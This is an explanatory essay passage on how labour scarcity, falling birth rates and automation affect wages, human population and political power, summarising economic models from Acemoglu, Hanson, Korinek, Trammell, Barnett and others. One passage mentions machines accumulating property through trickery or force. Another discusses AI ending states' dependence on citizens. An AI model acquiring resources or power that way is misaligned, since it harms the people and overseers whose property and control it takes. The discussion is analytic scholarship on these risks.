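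As a simplified example, suppose a lord can spend 200 pence a year on guards to make a peasant work 50 extra days without pay. If a day's work is worth 3 pence, the lord gets 150 pence of work, and the guards aren't worth hiring. If a shortage of workers raises the value of a day's work to 5 pence, he gets 250 pence of work, and hiring the guards is profitable. But if a nearby town is also short of workers and takes in runaways, he may need to spend 300 pence on guards, which would make hiring them unprofitable again.

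There is evidence that employers coerce workers more when labour is scarce. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 and found that lords demanded more forced labour where there were fewer people relative to the land. In nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving a job early, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions increased when demand for labour was high. Scarce workers therefore gain most when they are free to leave. Cheap machines would weaken the incentive both to raise wages and to coerce workers, because a lord who could rent a reaping machine would have less need of labourers.

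### Seventy years of falling births

Most modern employers can't hold workers by force, so they have to respond to a labour shortage in other ways. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to pay and output where births had been low, comparing 107 countries between 1970 and 2020 and 722 American local labour markets between 1960 and 2020.

Comparing economic growth directly with population growth would be misleading, because prosperous places attract migrants and have lower death rates. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used births per 100 people twenty years before each period began. Parents in 1950 are unlikely to have known how fast their country would grow after 1970. The researchers also accounted for how rich each place was at the start and how many younger and older adults it had.

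The table shows what was associated with a birth rate one percentage point lower. That is a large difference, since the world rate fell by about two points between 1950 and 2025. The last column is also adjusted for education, urbanisation and region and, in the American figures, for the importance of farming and manufacturing.

| Outcome | Main estimate | With all the extra controls |
|---|---|---|
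| Output per working-age adult, by country | +26% | +4% (not statistically significant) |
| Wages, by American area | +16% | +7% |

The wage figures hold the mix of age, sex, race and education constant, so they don't rise merely because the workforce has become older and more experienced.

Total output did not change significantly, so smaller workforces seem to have produced about as much as larger ones would have. By the study's calculation, thirty years after the smaller generations began work, the workforce was about 16% smaller, which on its own should have reduced output by nearly 10%. But productivity, measured as the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, was about 16% higher, more than enough to make up the loss.

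Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to labour-saving technology. Countries with low birth rates exported more high-tech goods, and a larger share of their patents were for computing and communications. Automation patents also increased, but the effect was statistically significant only in the first decade. The capital stock seems to have grown too, though that estimate is imprecise. Standard growth theory predicts it would shrink.

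The study found little support for other explanations. Women were no more likely to work where births had been low. Young adults in low-birth American areas were more likely to have a degree, but this could explain only about 1.5 percentage points of a wage gain of 10% or more.

The study also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from that of having fewer people overall. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. Across 31 countries, losing an extra 1% of the population as soldiers was associated with about 10% higher output per person in 1985. Civilian deaths were associated with lower output, but the association was not statistically significant. With so few countries, much of the result could come from a handful such as Germany and Japan, which lost many soldiers and then recovered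 quickly for several reasons.

### How convincing is the result?

The country comparison is fragile. The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that the estimate shrinks as controls are added, so unmeasured differences between countries might explain the rest. If the main estimate were right, birth rates in 1950 would account for about three quarters of the gap in growth between the United States and Mexico since 1970, leaving little room for differences in government, schools or law.

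Smith also objects that finding no significant effect on total output is different from finding that output didn't fall. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 30%.

The American wage result holds up better, but Smith suspects it reflects where talented people moved. Coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and later attracted skilled workers and research laboratories from the rest of the country. The study's figures partly support this explanation, since the wage effect drops from 16% to about 5% when small areas count as much as large cities. But wages in the low-birth areas didn't pull ahead until the smaller generations had reached working age, as we would expect if a shortage of workers raised pay.

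In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) assessed the study for journalists through the Science Media Center Germany. The three economists disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis is and doubted that the results carry over to today's decline in births. Prettner was largely favourable. He considered the methods careful and the link from past birth rates to growth plausible, but noted that earlier research had also found other ways in which economies adjust, including more education and higher employment.

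The doubt about today's decline matters more for predicting wages. The data include no fertility rate close to 0.8. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, argues that a country whose generations shrink by a quarter may behave quite differently from one whose generations shrink by more than half. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't cover changes this rapid.

In *Population Aging and Economic Growth*, Kotschy and Bloom used country data from 1950 to 2015 to project that ageing will slow growth in much of the world between 2020 and 2050, although healthier older people could offset much of this by working longer. Both studies could be right, because output per worker can rise while output per person falls. If 60 out of 100 people work and each produces $100,000, output per person is $60,000. If only 50 work and each produces 10% more, output per person falls to $55,000.

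### Scarcity can undermine itself

If labour-saving technology explains these results, a shortage of workers also creates a market for machines that replace them. In the wage example, nobody rents the machine while it costs 10% more than a person. When the workforce halves, the machine's makers gain customers and a reason to improve it. If they cut its cost to 10% below the old wage, the remaining workers earn less than they did before the shortage. A later rise in births wouldn't restore the old wage, because people would still know how to build the machine.

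At the end of 1964, the US government ended a programme that had supplied farms with hundreds of thousands of Mexican seasonal workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that the wages of the remaining farm workers rose no faster in the states that lost the most Mexican workers than elsewhere. Farmers in those states bought machines where they could, and California's tomato growers switched to a mechanical harvester within a few years.

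Ageing seems to have a similar effect on factories. In *Secular Stagnation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that aged faster had not grown more slowly in recent decades, and suggested that these countries had automated faster. They later tested this directly and found that ageing countries installed more robots, especially in industries that relied on young and middle-aged workers. South Korea fits the pattern, with a very low birth rate and more robots per factory worker than any other country, but it also has large car and electronics industries, which buy many robots in every country.

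Acemoglu and colleagues' model describes how the process can affect the whole economy. A technology company chooses how much of young people's work to automate, and automates more when they become scarce. For each 1% fall in the number of young workers, total output changes by

−s × (1 − a/b) per cent.

Here s is young workers' share of income, a is the percentage by which 1% more automation reduces what an extra young worker adds to output, and b is the percentage by which the same increase reduces the benefit of automating further. If s is 0.4, a is 0.5 and b is 1, output falls by 0.2%, compared with 0.4% without new technology. If a is 1.5 instead, output rises by 0.2%.

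Output therefore rises only if automation greatly reduces the value of young people's work. The same equations imply that automation always offsets part of the wage rise young workers get from being scarce, and can more than offset it. The gains go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers.

Smith notices a conflict between the new study and Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots lower wages. The two may be compatible, because the average wage across all ages can rise even if the young workers whose jobs the machines take over gain nothing.

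A shortage of workers can discourage invention. If a technology assists workers instead of replacing them, fewer workers means fewer people to use it, so companies have less reason to develop it. Smith adds that a smaller population buys less of everything, which also weakens the incentive to invent.

Low birth rates probably affect how quickly employers adopt AI more than how quickly it improves. An AI company that can sell its software worldwide has good reason to automate a $60,000 job whether or not workers are scarce. But a Japanese care home that can't fill its vacancies will be more willing to try that software than one with plenty of applicants.

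### What happens to countries with fewer workers

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, give another reason to doubt that scarcity will raise wages much. They model 17 regions containing 99% of the world's population and compare the results under the UN's 2017 and 2024 population projections. The UN projected in 2017 that China would have about 1.03 billion people in 2100, but cut that to 640 million in 2024.

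If the workforce shrank in the same proportion and capital stayed the same, Chinese wages would rise by about 17% under the formula above. In the model, the average wage in 2100 is only about 2% higher, because investors can move their money to countries with more workers or better technology. By then, they hold about a third of China's assets abroad.

The remaining workers also have more pensioners to support. China's payroll tax in 2100 is 38% under the newer projection, compared with 28% under the older one. A worker who bore the whole tax would take home about 12% less, even though workers would be scarcer and earn slightly more before tax.

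Population has a much larger effect on the size of each economy. The table gives shares of world output in 2100. "Transformative" automation means capital's share of American income rises from 34% to 60% by 2050.

| Population projection | Automation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 2017 | Recent pace | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| UN 2024 | Recent pace | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| UN 2024, lower fertility everywhere | Recent pace | 16.5% | 11.3% |
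| UN 2024, no US immigration from 2025 | Recent pace | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| UN 2017 | Transformative | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| UN 2024 | Transformative | 25.3% | 16.9% |

If automation continues at its recent pace, China's lead over the United States shrinks from about 14 percentage points to half a point in the newer projection, mainly because of lower Chinese births. America's share depends heavily on immigration, which contributes more to workforce growth than the country's birth rate does. With transformative automation, the United States pulls well ahead because capital flows to the countries that use the new technology first.

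In the model, countries adopt a labour-saving technology when their own labour is expensive enough to make it worthwhile. The United States therefore adopts transformative automation immediately, and China adopts it in 2042. Under the older projection, which had more Chinese workers, China would have adopted it in 2044, so the scarcity of workers brings adoption forward by only two years.

These forecasts depend on the assumption that the United States keeps a technological lead over China all century. It already looks doubtful that China will lag for so long, since it leads the world in developing and adopting robots, according to MIT. Benzell and colleagues also set the pace of invention in advance, so a shortage of workers can't speed it up the way it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

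The model's results for sub-Saharan Africa show that a region with a large workforce might still produce little of the world's output. Under the newer projection, the region outside South Africa has about a quarter of the world's people in 2100. Its labour is so cheap that it never adopts the new technology, and investment goes elsewhere. It produces 3.9% of the world's output if automation continues at its recent pace, and 2.4% if automation is transformative.

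## Human numbers in an economy of machines

Raising a worker takes about twenty years, but a factory can build a machine in weeks. If machines could do everything that workers do, their owners would keep adding them as long as each additional machine earned enough to cover its upkeep. In 1798, Thomas Malthus described human population growing in much the same way.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus argued that population tends to grow until food runs short. When wages rise, couples marry earlier and more of their children survive. But the amount of farmland stays the same, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again.

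Suppose output is

(land × labour)^0.5

with one unit of land, and each person needs one unit of output to survive and raise a replacement. One person produces 1 unit. Four people produce only 2, or half a unit each, which isn't enough to keep their numbers up. The population settles at 1, which could stand for a million people. If better ploughs double what each worker can do, output per person rises to 1.41 at first. The population then grows to 2, where output is also 2 and everyone is as poor as before.

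*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) attributes the escape from this trap to the Industrial Revolution, after which invention outpaced population growth. Births also fell as incomes rose, perhaps because faster technological change made schooling more valuable, as Galor and Weil argue. Land also matters less now. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that natural resources earn less than 5% of output. In the example, where land earns half of output, doubling the population cuts income per person by 29%. If land earned 5%, and businesses built enough equipment for the newcomers, the cut would be about 3%.

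Machines could bring back the Malthusian mechanism. Parents chose to have smaller families as they became richer, but a company has no similar reason to stop building profitable machines.

### Machine workers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models an economy in which the price of computers halves every two years. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs they are best at, and wages rise as the economy grows. Once a computer can replace a person for less than the wage, firms add machine workers until the wage falls to what the machine costs, and from then on wages fall as fast as computer prices.

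Growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year under assumptions that Hanson considered cautious. The table applies those rates to a household that starts with $60,000 in wages and $10,000 in capital income.

| Years after machines match workers | Yearly wage | Yearly income from capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $1,900 | $900,000 |

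The household's total income dips to $55,000 and then rises steeply, while a family with no capital ends up with $1,900. The household gets the income in the last column only if it keeps its share of the world's capital by reinvesting as much as other owners do.

The speed of these changes is doubtful. Hanson assumed that firms could build machines instantly and that computer prices would keep halving. As support, Hanson cited an earlier projection, based on historical growth rates, that such rapid growth would start around 2025, but the world economy is still growing by only about 3% a year.

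### Who owns the land

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats both people and machines as suppliers of labour that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Machines don't need desires to multiply in this sense. A data centre that earns enough to pay for a second one does so in the same way as a family that can afford to feed another child.

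To add machines to the farming example, let each do the work of four people and need one unit of output for its upkeep. Output is now

(land × E)^0.5, where E = people + 4 × machines.

An extra unit of effective labour, E, adds 0.5/√E to output. A machine supplies four units, so it adds 2/√E. Machines multiply until each new one adds only 1, the cost of its upkeep, which happens when E reaches 4 and output is 2. A person supplies one unit of labour and earns 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs to live on. The landowners collect half of output, or 1, as rent.

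If people own the land, a population of N has an income of 0.25N + 1 and needs N, so it settles at 1.33, a third more than before there were machines. If they don't own the land and have only their wages, the population shrinks towards zero. The wage would fall further, to 0.125, if the rent paid for more machines.

The same calculation for other machines gives the following results.

| People each machine can replace | Human wage | Land rent | Population if people own all the land | Share of the land needed to support a population of 1 |
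|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.78 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 4% |

A machine that does the work of fewer than two people doesn't cover its upkeep here, so nobody builds it. Beyond that point, better machines reduce wages but raise rents by more, and people can survive on a smaller share of the land. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the land people own and how it is divided among them. If one family in ten owned all of it, the other nine would still have only their wage of 0.25 and would need help from the owners or the state.

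The populations in the table are upper limits, because people in rich countries no longer have as many children as they can feed. Suppose the population is 0.5 and each machine can replace four people. Without machines, the shortage of workers would raise the wage from 0.5 to 0.71. With them, the wage stays at 0.25, since machines replace the missing workers. But each person's share of the rent is 2, compared with 1 for a population of 1, so income per person is 2.25 instead of 1.25. Low birth rates would still make people richer, but only if they owned land.

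### Three possible escapes

Korinek's general result is that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: people keep all the rents, machines have no use for the resources that people's goods require, or machines depend on something only human labour can produce.

People own nearly everything today, so they start out receiving the rents. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), which presents a later version of the model, describes how they could lose them. Machines could accumulate property legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, through trickery or force. A small difference in patience would be enough. If people sold 1% of their remaining land each year to pay for consumption, their share would fall below 75% in 29 years, too little to support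 the original population when each machine can replace four people.

Korinek suggests paying everyone a subsistence income or giving people restricted property rights, which could mean land they may use but not sell. A subsistence income for a population of 1 would take 75% of the rent with the same machines, and 36% with machines that replace ten people. Whether governments would keep enforcing such rules is a political question.

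Korinek also compares large technology companies to machines that accumulate wealth for themselves, because the companies spend heavily on improving themselves and their shareholders have little control over them. The comparison is premature, since people still own the shares and can sell them.

Machines would probably have a use for some of the resources people need. For example, solar farms that power computers can replace wheat fields. The shortage may be a long way off, because Trammell and Korinek point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 3% a year, closing that gap would take about 280 years. At Hanson's growth rate of 45%, it would take 19 years.

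Cheap goods don't solve the problem either. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation makes manufactured goods ever cheaper, while the supply of land and good locations stays fixed. Suppose two people have savings of 1 each, one of them also owns all the land, and factory goods cost almost nothing. If both spend half their wealth on the use of land, its total rent is 2. The owner then has 3 to spend and the other person has 1, so the owner uses three quarters of the land.

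The remaining way for workers to keep their bargaining power is for machines to depend on human labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a case in which people keep an essential physical task because automating it would take more computing power than exists. If the task employs a million people and replacing each one takes 100 units of computing power, their jobs are safe while the world has fewer than 100 million units. But better software could reduce the requirement to 10 units per worker, which would lower that threshold to 10 million.

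*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how AI's dependence on people could protect them. Copies of an AI system share software and data centres, so a single fault can disable many of them, and people then decide which systems to restart. If they favour the systems that have helped them, helpful systems become more common. And if AI can't recover without people, a decline in human numbers weakens AI too, which prevents the human population from falling to zero.

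This protection weakens as AI learns to restart itself. Human decline can then reinforce itself, because a smaller population can restart fewer systems, so AI gains less from helping people. Lo and Zhao assume a simple relationship between AI's behaviour and human population growth and do not model parents' decisions. Their model gives good reason to think that dependence matters, but it can't predict how many people there would be.

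Jobs that people prefer other people to do, such as singing or leading worship, don't meet Korinek's condition. If people owned nothing that machines needed, they couldn't buy food with what they earned by singing to one another.

### Would wages fall below subsistence?

The land example makes two strong assumptions about wages: that land earns half of all output, and that machines are perfect substitutes for people, so four people are always worth exactly as much as one machine. Economists disagree about what would happen under full automation if these assumptions were relaxed.

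Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the short run, AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories and railways they would work with, so each extra worker would add little to output. Faster invention might offset this for many years. In the long run, Barnett expects invention to reach physical limits, after which land and energy would limit production. The cost of running a machine would then set the wage, and running a machine could cost less than feeding a person.

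To show that invention can't continue at the same pace for ever, Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth must slow eventually, but not to think it will slow within a century.

Barnett accepts the common argument that people would still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, namely those where machines outperform them by the least, but points out that this doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine costs 20 cents an hour to run and picks ten baskets of fruit in that time, while a person picks one. Nobody would pay the person more than 2 cents an hour. If machines were so scarce that hiring one cost $200 an hour, the person could earn $20. Comparative advantage therefore supports wages only while there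 are too few machines to do all the work.

Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that, in economic theory, full automation could raise or lower wages. It greatly increases output but greatly reduces labour's share of it, and wages depend on which change is larger. The table uses three of Trammell's equations, with human labour and its productivity set to 1. Figures can be compared within each column but not between columns.

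| Amount of machine capital | Wage with perfect substitutes | Wage with imperfect substitutes | Wage with perfect substitutes and a fixed resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 101 | 0.005 |

If machines are perfect substitutes for people and no resource is fixed, new robots are like immigrants who bring their own tools, so wages stay the same. If people's work differs even slightly from machines' work, adding machines makes people's work more valuable. Wages then rise about fiftyfold in the table, although labour's share of income drops from 50% to 1%. Wages fall when machines are perfect substitutes and have to share a fixed resource with people.

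Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that when only machines improve, wages fall if the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is higher than 1 divided by the fixed resource's share of output. For wages to fall, the elasticity has to be above 20 if land earns 5% of output, or above 2 if land earns half. Wabenga Yango's threshold of about 3 fits the same rule, where the fixed resource is ordinary capital, which earns about a third of output.

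This suggests that wages are most at risk soon after full automation, while factories and power stations are still scarce. As businesses build more of them, only land and other natural resources remain fixed, and wages could recover unless people and machines are very close substitutes. But the share of income going to natural resources might not stay at 5%. If machines can't do without some scarce resource, its share will rise towards 100% as the machines multiply.

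Wages can also fall when no resource is fixed, because investment may shift from tools for people to machines that work alone. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, some factories use only robots and others combine people with equipment. If people and equipment each earn half the income in the mixed factories, making robots ten times as productive cuts wages to a tenth. Better technology for workers can prevent this, but if equipment earns a third of the income instead, as capital roughly does today, that technology has to improve more than half as fast as robots do.

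*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates full automation in 5 years and in 20 years. In both cases wages rise at first and then collapse. Trammell objects that the low level at which wages settle depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold constant, and reports that Korinek agreed the choice had no particular justification. In another of the paper's scenarios, society reserves jobs such as priest and judge for people, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages rising. That requires customers with money, so it works best if many people own capital.

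Barnett and Trammell both expect wages to fall if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and a scarce resource limits production, but they differ over how much weight to give that case. The small share of income that natural resources earn today favours Trammell's more open view, while the slow pace of building factories supports Barnett's concern about the next few decades. Both expect people could live well on other income even if wages collapsed.

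### What happened to working horses

Hanson compares workers to horses, which became more useful as carriages improved but were later replaced by cars. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed, so comparative advantage did not save them.

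The United States still has more than six million horses, mostly for riding, racing and other recreation. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has fluctuated since motor vehicles replaced them but has not approached zero. People might likewise remain in demand for childcare, sport or religious services even after machines can do everything else.

The analogy between workers and horses fails mainly because horses could not own anything. People can own shares in companies that make machines, receive dividends, and vote to tax the machines. Owners also bred fewer horses when there was less work for them, whereas parents have children for reasons that have little to do with employers' needs. People without property or political influence would be closer to the horses' position, since they would depend on what the owners of machines chose to spend money on.

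Korinek argues that machines would not always need people as customers. In the land example, four machines could produce four units of output and use all of it for their own upkeep, with no people in the economy. This would require someone to let the machines keep what they earned.

### Families that stay large

In the example so far, everyone has the same number of children. If some families or cultures have more, and their children do the same, they will make up a growing share of the population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades.

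Suppose 2% of people belong to a group that doubles in size each generation, while everyone else has 1.4 children per woman, so each of their generations is two thirds the size of the last. The table gives the size of each generation in millions.

| Generation | Group with large families | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 65 | 69 |
| 3 | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| 5 | 64 | 13 | 77 |
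| 6 | 128 | 9 | 137 |

The total falls by more than half before it recovers, and takes about 180 years to pass its starting point. The outcome also depends on how many children stay in the group. If half of them left and had small families like everyone else, the group would stay at 2 million and the total would eventually shrink to 8 million.

The Amish, a religious community in North America, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000, doubling roughly every 20 years. At that pace they would need almost two more centuries to match today's US population. But high birth rates don't always last. French-speaking Catholics in Quebec had some of the highest birth rates in the rich world until the mid-twentieth century, and some of the lowest within a generation.

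Differences between families have existed throughout the long fall in fertility without stopping it, so changes in culture have so far outweighed inheritance. Inheritance also changes fertility much more slowly than AI is developing. If inheritance did eventually outweigh culture, Malthus's limit would apply to people again, and better machines would raise that limit but not remove it. In the land example, a population of 0.5 that owns the land has an income of 2.25 per person, but if high-fertility groups raised the population to 1.33, everyone would be back at subsistence.

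### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Malthus saw each extra person as someone else to feed. In most modern theories of growth, extra people are also a benefit, because some of them have ideas that everyone can use. Jones asks what happens in these theories if the population shrinks for ever. If the number of people doing research falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. In this outcome, which Jones calls the Empty Planet, knowledge stops growing and living standards level off while the population dwindles.

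If income per person initially grows by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person eventually levels off at 2.7 times today's level. The figure falls to between 1.6 and 1.9 times after accounting for evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Income per person would not level off in a small population that stayed the same size, because people would keep finding ideas, though more and more slowly.

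Smaller populations might even benefit each person, according to *speed of history*, because research has diminishing returns. Under one of Jones's estimates of those returns, halving the population reduces the number of new ideas per year by about 41%, so each remaining person contributes 19% more. But this compares a large population with a smaller one, and doesn't apply to a population that never stops shrinking. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds that productivity can grow faster than the population falls if research is effective enough.

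Jones acknowledges that AI could overturn the result by producing ideas without people. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a seminar on an early version of the paper, the economist Rachael Ngai doubted that this would happen soon, partly because AI systems had a precision of less than 10% when identifying someone drinking coffee in a video. That objection is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

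Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. Computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation like Jones's to estimate that rapid growth in AI research could bring more than 300 years of ordinary progress in a decade. It also considers a less favourable case, in which extra researchers eventually add little because they must wait for experiments that can only be run one after another.

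Automating research might not be enough to sustain growth if people still had to produce goods, including computers. Fewer people would then make fewer computers, which would produce fewer ideas. Suppose growth jumped to 10% a year when AI took over research, while the population kept shrinking by 1% a year. Trammell and Korinek's equation, combined with Jones's and the usual estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, implies that income per person would still level off, at about 4.6 times today's. It might not level off if most research were like that on computer chips and software, where extra effort has produced much larger gains. If machines did both the research and the production, growth would no longer depend on the number of people.

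AI could also weaken one argument for encouraging births. In Jones's model, people have fewer children than would be best for society because parents don't consider the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else. Jones warns that governments could act too late, because once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, there is so much knowledge per person that the extra ideas no longer justify a growing population. If AI supplied most new ideas, that justification could disappear much sooner, even while employers still needed workers.

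## Why states have needed their people

If machines did all the work, people could still live on rents, dividends or state payments, but only while governments protected their property and kept up the payments. So far, governments have had practical reasons to look after their people, who work, pay taxes, serve in the army and can rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states responsive to their citizens, and that AI could end it.

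### Four threats

People can put pressure on a ruler by threatening to revolt, stop working, stop paying taxes or refuse to fight. As with the cook and the restaurant owner, the strength of each threat depends on how much damage it would do.

A strike deprives the ruler of whatever the strikers would have produced. In late 1978, about 37,000 Iranian oil workers walked out, and output fell from some 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The Shah, whose government depended on oil revenue, fled the country in January. The oil strikers were only about one in a thousand Iranians, so a strike's leverage depends on how much production it stops rather than how many people join it. Automation reduces the production lost when workers in most jobs strike, but it can increase the leverage of the few technicians who keep the machines running, until other machines can do that too.

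When people stop paying tax, the ruler loses revenue. Taxes on work are the largest source of government income, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. They cite a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from them, as a share of national income:

L/(1 + εL)

where L is the labour share and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5% of national income when labour's share is 60%, about 26% when it is 36%, and only 9% when it is 10%. A government in the last position would have to tax capital or AI instead, and a tax boycott by ordinary people would do it little harm. It could still tax what people buy, but if they live on state payments, that only takes back the government's own money.

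Soldiers who refuse to fight can leave a ruler defenceless. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied the day after some of them fired on protesters, and the tsar abdicated within a week. A ruler who can find other soldiers loses much less. In 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so other officers led the troops instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered.

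People without jobs can still revolt, and a revolt can overthrow a ruler. But it usually succeeds only if the security forces stop defending the ruler. In Bahrain in 2011, more than 100,000 people marched against the government in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. The monarchy survived because its police included many recruits from abroad and Saudi Arabia sent troops. Automated forces, like those foreign recruits, would have no relatives in the crowd.

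Needing people can also make rulers harsher. *Landowners and democracy* finds that landowners who relied on a large supply of labour often resisted democracy, especially before the 1970s. In Prussia they pressed legislators to keep restrictions on voting. As with serfdom, cheap machines would weaken this motive for repression.

### Why elites shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to avoid revolution. Promising people money would not have been enough, because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Once it passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and people who foresee this won't accept the promise. With the vote, they can set taxes themselves even when there is no threat of revolt.

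*Our Argument*, a chapter of a later book, describes this as turning de facto power (what a group can do by force) into de jure power (what the political system allows it to decide).

Suppose the elite pays each poor person $10,000 in any year when revolt is possible, and nothing in other years. If revolt is possible one year in ten, the payments average about $1,000 a year. People who expect a revolution to bring them $4,000 a year would reject them, but they would accept a vote that brought them $10,000 every year. If revolt were possible nine years in ten, the payments would average $9,000, and the elite could keep power by continuing to pay.

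This may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s without giving up control. German men could already vote for the national parliament, but it couldn't appoint ministers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the Nobel Prize in economics, gives a simplified version of the theory in which an elite that could make binding promises would never share power.

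By this argument, if surveillance made revolt possible only rarely, people in an automated economy would have less reason to believe that a promised basic income would last, unless they had some power to enforce the promise.

### When revolt is worthwhile

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use a version of the theory in which revolts can fail. Put simply, people revolt if

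p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is what each rebel would gain from a new government, and c is the cost of taking part, including the risk of prison or death. The table treats c as worth $30,000.

| Situation | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Expected gain | Revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Better surveillance | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
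| Better surveillance and lost wages | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Automated police as well | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | No |

People who have lost their wages have more to gain from a new government, so automating jobs can make revolt more likely. Automating the police has the opposite effect. (The condition assumes that only those who take part share the gains. Otherwise each person would prefer to stay at home and let others take the risk.)

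A ruler who expects a revolt can share power or repress the revolt. Sharing power is better for the ruler if repression would cost more than the ruler would lose under democracy. The cost of repression includes the police and the output lost when people strike or work badly.

Suppose democracy would cost the ruler $50 billion a year, while repression would cost $75 billion, made up of $15 billion in policing and $60 billion in lost output. The ruler shares power. If machines took over half the work, the lost output would fall to $30 billion, and repression would be cheaper than democracy, at $45 billion. If the work stayed the same but policing became almost free, repression would still cost about $60 billion, and the ruler would still share power. In this example, needing the workers less matters more than having cheap police.

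Automation could also mean that the owners of machines have more to lose from democracy, because voters would have more capital income to tax. On the other hand, a very rich elite could keep everyone comfortable by giving up a small part of its income. It could do that without sharing power, but it could also later decide to stop paying.

### Tests and critics

British history offers some support. In 1830, farm labourers across southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. They could no longer threaten to stop threshing, but they could still frighten the people in power by rioting. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

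A threat from the poor can lead rulers to make a deal with another group. The rioters themselves gained little. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Afterwards, only 813,000 of about 24 million people could vote.

To test the theory more widely, Aidt and Jensen used revolutions in other European countries between 1820 and 1938 as a measure of how afraid rulers were. News of an uprising in Paris could alarm the Danish king whatever was happening in Denmark. Riots at home would have been an unsuitable measure, because reform and unrest can cause each other. One extra revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of an electoral reform. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that would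 mean a chance of about 7%.

Revolutions abroad could also spread democratic ideas, or share a cause with reform at home, such as a bad harvest. Aidt and Jensen adjusted for income, education, war and other differences. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Revolutions abroad therefore probably did encourage reform, though the result can't show whether rulers acted from fear or from conviction.

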